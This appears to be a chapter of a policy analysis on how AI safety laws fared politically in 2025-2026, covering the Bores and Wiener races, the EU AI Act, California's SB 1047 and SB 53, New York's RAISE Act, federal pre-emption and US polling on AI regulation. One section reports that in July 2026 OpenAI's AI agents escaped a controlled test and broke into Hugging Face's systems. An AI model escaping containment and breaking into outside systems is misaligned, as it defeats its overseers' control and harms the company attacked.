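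Scott Wiener did better. As a California state senator, he had written the state's 2025 law on advanced AI and an earlier, stricter bill that the governor vetoed. In October 2026, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind his campaign for Congress (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Nancy Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, for the San Francisco seat she was giving up, but Wiener won it in November (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Chan conceded the day after the vote (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

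### What these races can show

One win and one loss are very weak evidence of whether voters punish sponsors of AI laws. If each man had an even chance of winning and his AI law made no difference, there would be one win and one loss half the time. If sponsoring the law had cut each man's chance to 30%, that result would still occur 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

Other factors also affected both races. Lasher had once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and the crowded field included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. New York's popular new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, endorsed candidates in three other congressional primaries held that day, and all three won, according to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026). He stayed out of this race (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Wiener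 had been a prominent legislator for a decade and was best known for his housing laws. AI still ranked well below the cost of living among voters' concerns.

Leading the Future's network ran advertisements attacking Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and made much less of his AI law. Its strategists apparently did not expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against a candidate for regulating AI. Although the network ran the advertisements because Bores had acted early, voters who abandoned him because of them were not punishing him for that.

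This is a disadvantage of leading on a technical danger, and it affects a bill's sponsor far more than colleagues who merely vote for it. Other legislators who see what happened to Bores may also decide to leave AI alone, whether or not the money decided the race. Wiener's victory, however, shows that a candidate can write strict AI rules and still win a seat in Congress. But he won in a heavily Democratic city, with millions of dollars from a group that supported him. A sponsor in a closely divided district, or without such a group, might do worse.

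A better test would use the hundreds of state legislators who voted on the New York and California laws. Researchers could compare how vote share changed for the laws' supporters and opponents in similar districts, much as Healy and Malhotra compared counties. Few of those legislators faced a campaign about AI, so the results would come closer to showing what voters do when nobody spends money to influence them. Both laws passed by large majorities, so the main difficulty would be finding enough opponents to compare.

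## AI laws passed before most voters cared

Legislators in New York and California passed their AI laws before AI mattered much to most voters, and the European Union had started even earlier. Several of these laws are now in force, so we can see what officials achieved without strong public demand and what they had to give up.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AI familiar to most people. The push came mainly from inside the EU's institutions. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president.

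Support for regulating AI was broad in Europe before most people had heard of the EU's proposed AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 4,006 people in eight EU countries in June 2021. Only 29.8% had heard of the proposal, compared with 65.6% who had heard of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Yet 76% said that laws setting ethical standards were important for trust in AI. That figure is weak evidence of demand for laws in particular, because at least 64% endorsed each of the other measures the researchers suggested.

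The proposal regulated AI mainly by how people used it. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include models helping people make weapons or escaping human control. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, but the final law of July 2024 kept binding rules.

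Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the EU's standards bodies missed two deadlines for technical standards on how companies should comply, and European leaders had begun to worry about falling behind other countries. In June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the rules (ComplexDiscovery, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, 2026). National governments then approved the change, calling it a step towards a more competitive Europe (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until August 2028.

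Voters had not asked for the delay. In YouGov's survey of seven EU countries, *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each country thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development.

The delay may have weakened the law less than it seems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of companies, so she had no reason to understate how much the changes loosened it. The postponed rules also mostly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not catastrophic risks. The chapter on general-purpose models kept its timetable. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

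### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. Its backers included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Wiener argued that legislators usually waited for a technology to do harm and should act first this time, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled.

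AI companies and investors fought the bill, and legislators weakened it before passing it. They replaced a planned regulatory agency with a nine-member board, and they stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties for unsafe practices unless harm had happened or was imminent.

Two polls taken a month apart gave opposite pictures of public opinion.

| Poll of likely California voters | Support SB 1047 | Oppose |
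|---|---|---|
| Bold Decision, August 2024 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, September 2024 | 62% | 25% |

The August question, printed in full in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), told people that small startups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill. The September question was fairer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, wrote it with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and included both sides' arguments. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results. The 55-point swing in the balance of opinion suggests that many people were reacting to the description they had just read. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

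Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. Even if the 62% figure was right, few of those voters were likely to base their vote on the bill, so he had little to fear from them. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed it.

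Newsom then asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how the state should regulate advanced AI. Wiener drew on their report to write a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's main provisions require large developers to publish their safety plans, create a way to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and protect employees who disclose dangers (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Anthropic, which had sought changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

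SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. A company must follow the plan it publishes but largely decides what the plan contains. The strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of what such a company takes in each year.

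### New York and Illinois

In New York, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

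New York kept one rule stricter than California's, requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than the 15 days California usually allows. The state also created an oversight office, which began registering companies in November 2026, and the attorney general set up an enforcement unit that month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

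Illinois has since gone further by requiring outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

| | Published safety plan | Incident reports | Outside audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
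| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes | No | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Starts in 2027 |

### Why early AI bills drew support from both parties

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied earlier state laws on narrower uses of AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 (about 2%) replied, none of them from California. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern.

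The researchers found no significant difference between the parties on whether to start now, but their sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so they could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The parties clearly differed on methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

The researchers also followed four debates that led to laws between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican legislator wanted to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When others objected, supporters dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect how it worked. Bail companies, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft the bill, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

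Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, insurance companies and civil rights groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI, which passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported it, and few others sided with the software's developers.

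Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early bills could attract both parties because neither had an established position on AI, the problem was still vague, and developers had not yet organised their lobbying. Legislators could also choose which existing policy area to attach a bill to, and so avoid the most divisive ones. The researchers say division could arise from how sponsors define the problem, how strict a rule they propose, which groups take part, and which policy area the bill falls into.

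The researchers also warn of a "pseudo-consensus" on mild rules, in which Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step while Republicans accept it to avoid anything stricter. They examined only bills that passed, and none of their four cases concerned catastrophic risk. But the warning fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure. Agreement on those laws is weak evidence that both parties would accept mandatory audits or limits on releasing models.

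### Federal attempts to override the states

Voters had not demanded a retreat from AI regulation either. Donald Trump barely mentioned AI in his 2024 campaign (Smith, 2025, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*). His administration nevertheless supported federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders later tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again, partly because their own members disagreed.

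That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose a national framework to Congress. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and Smith reports that the White House had already scaled this one back. In a survey soon afterwards, Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in homes and businesses. Their institute opposes pre-emption, but the Senate vote suggests that many politicians also thought it was hard to defend.

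Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and arranged early government access to models with strong hacking abilities. He had withdrawn it at the last minute a week earlier, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. His chief of staff, treasury secretary and national cyber director revived it against the wishes of his AI adviser, David Sacks. As with the ozone treaty under Reagan, officials inside the administration decided the outcome. Ball, the critic of SB 1047, called the order a mistake that prepared the way for licensing AI models. But companies can decline to take part, and a president can revoke the order.

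That same week, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill. It would give the federal centre that tests AI models $100 million a year and adopt disclosure rules similar to those in California and New York. Licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, a stricter test than Illinois set. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them.

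Transformer called the bill the best on AI safety so far but expected it to fail. Several AI safety groups opposed its pre-emption clause, House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were also sceptical. Most of these objections had little to do with whether voters wanted audits.

### Whether early laws helped later efforts

Supporters of early action can point to how much later officials borrowed. New York rewrote its law to match California's, Illinois restored a form of the audits that Newsom had vetoed, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft took ideas from the states. In September 2026 Hochul said New York might also require an AI "kill switch", similar to a rule in SB 1047 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Borrowing does not prove that these officials would otherwise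 have done nothing. SB 1047 also never became law, so a failed bill can sometimes give later officials provisions to borrow.

The state laws also gave their supporters something to trade. Companies disliked having different rules in each state, so Obernolte and Trahan could offer them pre-emption in exchange for federal audits. Senator Anderson made the same kind of trade in 1957, when he attached public hearings to reactor insurance.

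Starting early probably saved time in Europe. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT's release and then worked at the same speed, the law would have appeared in early 2026, when EU leaders were trying to reduce regulation. Legislators could add rules for general-purpose models because they were already negotiating a bill.

There is also a strong case that inattention makes laws easy to dilute. California dropped audits, New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, and the EU postponed rules on high-risk systems despite polls favouring regulation. The 2026 package that postponed the EU rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth banned practice, and it took effect this December. Legislators thus added a ban whose purpose anyone could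 understand while delaying rules that few people were paying attention to. The ban probably also cost most companies little, so public attention may not be the whole explanation.

New York exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This concession could make it harder for public demand for regulation to grow, because voters cannot learn about near misses from reports they cannot read. Secrecy may encourage companies to report honestly and keep security flaws from attackers, but New York could still publish summaries without company names, as California's law requires from 2027.

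It is easier to show that the laws were weakened than to show why. Companies would have lobbied against strict rules even if voters had been paying attention, and Newsom's veto suggests that the alternative to a weak law in 2025 may have been no law. Most of the weakening in California and New York also happened before the governors signed, when a bill's sponsors most needed votes and signatures. By November 2026, Congress had not overridden either state's law, even though AI was still not a leading issue for most voters.

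The evidence therefore favours acting early, mainly because of what that makes possible later. Without much public pressure, officials won disclosure rules and small new agencies, but few limits on what companies could build or release. When a public dispute over slowing AI broke out in September 2026, California's reporting rules had been in force for eight months, while New York's oversight office was just announcing its first full-time employee.

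## Public demand for AI rules, and how far party leaders move it

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked for their industry to slow down, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Most Americans already wanted stricter AI rules, so the dispute was a rare chance to see whether a party leader can talk his supporters out of wanting protection from a technical danger.

### What Americans want

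The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20. Of those surveyed, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little. Among the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% agreed, so the demand for rules does not come only from people who dislike the technology.

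Reuters and the polling company Ipsos got similar answers from registered voters in a six-day poll that ended on October 5. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Majorities also thought that the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all. A third of Republicans thought this of the administration, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

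In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Interviewers spoke to 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27.

More specific proposals also poll well. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested several, and the domestic ones came from bills in Congress. In nearly all the competitive states and districts it covered, two-thirds of each party's supporters backed every proposal, including one to regulate large-scale AI programs.

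Advocacy groups have published polls with the same result. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), for example, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February, along with voters in ten congressional districts. Polls from advocacy groups deserve less weight, because the two California polls on SB 1047 showed how far a campaigner's choice of words can move the answers. In this case, though, pollsters with no stake in the matter reached the same conclusion.

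Most of these answers probably reflect real opinions. Several pollsters found majorities in both parties over eight months, using differently worded questions, and 78% of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But the questions mentioned almost no drawbacks apart from slower development, so the answers are better evidence of a general wish for caution than of support for any particular law.

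### How the answers change with the question

Support for halting AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

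Poll results also depend on how easily people can avoid answering. Between September 17 and 20, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI down would be good or bad. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that 55% called it good and 13% bad, which leaves about a third unsure or not answering. The 77% who chose slowing or stopping in Quinnipiac's poll therefore probably include many people with only a mild preference.

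Questions about China show most clearly what people would give up for safety. When Quinnipiac asked about safety and competition with China separately, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least half of respondents must have given both answers (81 + 69 − 100 = 50).

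Most people choose safe AI development over staying ahead of other countries when they have to pick one. In a Fox News poll of registered voters (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025), eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

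The majority disappears when respondents are told that caution might make the United States lose its lead. In the Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

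The comparison is rough because these polls differed in more than their mention of China, but an older survey supports it. The survey came from America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group that warned AI limits might help China. About 66% of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. The prospect of China becoming the world leader weakened that support, but even then only a minority favored rapid development.

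An opponent of AI rules can therefore persuade some voters in both parties by making them think about a drawback of the rules, without having to convince them that AI is safe.

### Why so much concern affects so few votes

Jain's survey for The Argument, an American magazine, covered 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. As Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

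That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority (27 − 25). The other 4% who named AI presumably had another concern, such as jobs. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 2% would be 6,000 people, enough to decide a close contest if they all voted on the issue, but most of them probably have other reasons to stay with their party.

Some people who call extinction likely in a survey may not believe it firmly enough to act on it, and others may believe it but feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worried most about losing his job, told the Associated Press that people could relate to the robots in the film *The Terminator*, but he said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

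Many more voters put household costs first. In an August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% said the cost of living would be the most important factor in their midterm vote, up nine points since January (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, said that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be, according to 商傳媒.

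AI became prominent in the midterm campaign, largely because of data centres and jobs. People blamed the centres for rising electricity prices, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. Many candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition, large corporations or illegal immigration.

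This kind of salience may not help catastrophic-risk regulation much. Voters can see a building site and read an electricity bill, but they can't see whether a company has tested a model properly. A legislator can satisfy opponents of data centres by restricting where companies build them, without regulating the safety of the models.

Public attention to the larger danger grew in September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Following the news takes less commitment than voting on the issue, but Jain's survey predates the dispute, and the share may have risen since from the 6% it found.

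### The president against the company heads

The dispute followed several months of bad news. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, saying AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade.

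Over the weekend of September 12 and 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate to slow development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On September 14, Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

Other politicians on the right disagreed with him. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, wanted federal action, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, favoured some guardrails. Congress passed nothing, and the House was in recess until November.

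Trump's post was an unusually pure cue from a party leader, because it offered little argument about the technology. If Republicans follow him on AI as they did in Barber and Pope's experiment, their support for regulation should have fallen after September 14.

### What Republicans said afterwards

A proper test would compare Republicans' answers to the same question, from the same pollster, shortly before and after the post. No pollster appears to have published both sets of answers.

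The questions that pollsters did repeat are less useful, partly because the published results do not separate the parties. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four (3 × √2), and the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

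Different pollsters asked similar questions before and after the post. In May, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 respondents about the same thing between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The table also pairs Annenberg's question about regulation with the one from Reuters/Ipsos.

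| Opinion | Date of poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | May | 77% | 68% |
| AI is developing too fast | Late September | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Early October | 80% | 61% |

Two comparisons of polls from before and after Trump's post point in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence of what the post did. Republicans look 14 points less worried about the pace of development after the post, while Democrats hardly moved. That would fit Trump having swayed his party, and if the second pollster's methods simply produced lower figures, the Democratic figure would probably have fallen too. But Republicans also look eight points more favourable to regulation than they were in the spring. The pollsters recruited their respondents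 differently, the questions about regulation did not match, and months passed between the polls in each pair.

Answers given after the post show that, whatever effect it had, it did not turn most Republicans against regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the post and ended on September 16. Of the Republicans in it, 73% gave priority to safety in AI and 18% to innovation. The poll names no sponsor, but its description of its methods closely matches the AI Policy Institute's, so it may be an advocacy poll. The AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos polls, which do not have this problem, also found Republican majorities who were worried about the pace of AI or wanted stricter rules.

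One reason may be that many of them did not know where Trump stood. When *Trump and AI* asked what the president put first, only 42% of Republicans said innovation, while 28% said safety and 30% were unsure. The interviews began a day after he called the safety warnings a hoax. In Zaller's terms, many Republicans seem not to have received the message. Others may have heard it but assumed that a president they liked must share their view.

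Republicans were also less sure of Trump on AI than in general. In the same poll, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were unsure. AP-NORC found that 31% of all adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

A better poll might still have found an effect. If a pollster had interviewed 400 Republicans in early September and another 400 after the post, the margin of error on the change would have been about seven points. That is small enough to detect a shift like the 15 points in Denmark, but not one like the four points from the state legislators' short letters.

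### Other influences in the same weeks

Even polls that asked the same question before and after that week could not have isolated Trump's influence, because the company heads had pushed opinion in the opposite direction a day or two before him. If, to use invented numbers, their warnings raised Republican support for regulation by six points and Trump's post lowered it by six, the polls would show no change even though both messages had changed opinion.

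The company heads were odd messengers, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% in the Politico poll thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. People may have found the warnings easier to believe because executives seldom ask for limits on their own products.

Bannon and Thune gave Republicans another reason not to follow Trump. A Republican who wanted AI rules could agree with a close ally of the president or with the party's Senate leader, without siding with Democrats. Most cue experiments attach a single leader's name to a policy, so they do not show what happens when a party's leaders disagree in public.

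The July break-in complicates the comparison with the spring polls. It gave everyone new evidence that AI systems could escape control, and Republicans who became more worried in July would have started September more worried than they were in spring. The dispute over data centres may also have lowered Trump's ratings on AI, since he had linked the two subjects himself and some people who rated him poorly may have been thinking about their electricity bills. According to Zapler, a poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that Republicans rejected a data centre in their own community by three to one. The same poll found that the share of Americans who rated Trump's handling of AI poorly had risen by seven points since March, to 57%.

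Longer trends also suggest that party matters. Republicans had been the more worried party, but Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had fallen by nine points since 2023. Among Democrats, that share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

Views on extinction are similarly divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end the human race. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

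Liberals may have become more worried about AI because Trump promotes it, which would be the repulsion that Nicholson found. They may also be responding reasonably to three years of more powerful AI. In that case, what needs explaining is why conservatives did not become more worried too. Their worry might have risen if Trump had not kept praising the technology, but polls cannot show how they would have answered without him.

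Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how serious AI's risks are than about whether to regulate them. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Politico found that 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's were in favour of a pause. Slightly fewer of Trump's voters, 40%, wanted companies to continue building powerful AI for its benefits.

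AI is still less partisan than most national issues. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points and the smallest of the eight. In each party, 22% expected the two to do about the same. The parties also barely differed on climate change at first, so AI may become more partisan.

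### Opinion, diplomacy and advisers

Trump soon softened his position. On September 29, after a White House lunch, he announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls. The agreement took the place of new federal rules and set no penalty for breaking it. In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping.

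Public opinion is one possible reason. The agreement came after two weeks of bad polls and five weeks before the midterm elections. Outside assessments also resemble the independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted. But Trump had not usually changed course because of polls. He kept promoting data centres when only 11% of Americans would want one nearby, and he kept his unpopular positions on tariffs and the war in Iran. If he had been following opinion closely, he could have supported a binding rule, which most Republicans also favoured.

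The companies' wishes explain the September agreement at least as well. Their leaders had asked for help in slowing down, and they were the people at the lunch. The agreement gave the companies shared promises with no regulator to enforce them. It also let Trump answer the warnings without asking Congress for a law or giving up his support for rapid growth.

Diplomacy is the more natural explanation for the November remark. Trump's main objection to slowing down was that China would gain an advantage, and a limit that bound both countries would remove that objection. Negotiating with Xi also gave him reasons to talk about AI that had nothing to do with American voters.

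Advisers may also have influenced him, as they had over the June order on testing AI models. But without an inside account of September or November, the dates alone can't show who persuaded him. Talking about guardrails also commits a president to very little, so the remark isn't evidence of a new policy.

If Trump did pursue limits with China, the public would probably be receptive. Americans were more willing to stop nuclear tests if the Soviet Union stopped too, and the Politico poll suggests that fear of falling behind is a similar obstacle to limiting AI today. Pollsters could test this by asking one random group about a slowdown by the United States alone and another about a slowdown that China had also accepted. Much higher support for the joint slowdown would mean that a president could win support by negotiating, without changing anyone's mind about AI.

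### A lack of demand or a lack of response

By December 2026 Congress had still not passed an AI safety law, and its members could not plausibly blame public opposition. Majorities of both parties' supporters wanted more regulation in the spring and again in the autumn, and most Republican supporters still wanted it after Trump attacked the warnings.

Members could more reasonably say that voters were not demanding any particular bill. The polls do not show whether people would prefer outside audits, licences or limits on model size, or what they would pay for them. This gives legislators a lot of freedom over the details, but the lack of demand for a particular bill is a weak reason to do nothing. Voters rarely specify the details of a safety rule, and they did not after Three Mile Island.

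Low salience is a better explanation. As in the earlier chlorine example, a member can ignore a large majority, which here includes 61% of Republicans, without losing many votes.

Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Other pollsters found small differences in opposite directions. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of voters preferred Democrats on AI and 46% preferred Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Voters who think both parties are equally bad on AI can't punish one by voting for the other.

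Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on the Annenberg survey, argues that the public is waiting to see what politicians will do, and that either party could gain by convincing people that it has the right approach. He is probably right that neither party would face much opposition from voters. How much either would gain is less certain, because a party could win the public's trust on AI and still gain few votes while most people vote on the cost of living.

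By late 2026, the main obstacle was therefore that officials were not responding to public demand, though voters made this easy by giving the issue low priority. A campaign to convince more Americans that AI is dangerous would mostly repeat what they already believe. It would help a bill more by persuading people who already agree to let the issue affect their vote, or by giving legislators some other reason to act.
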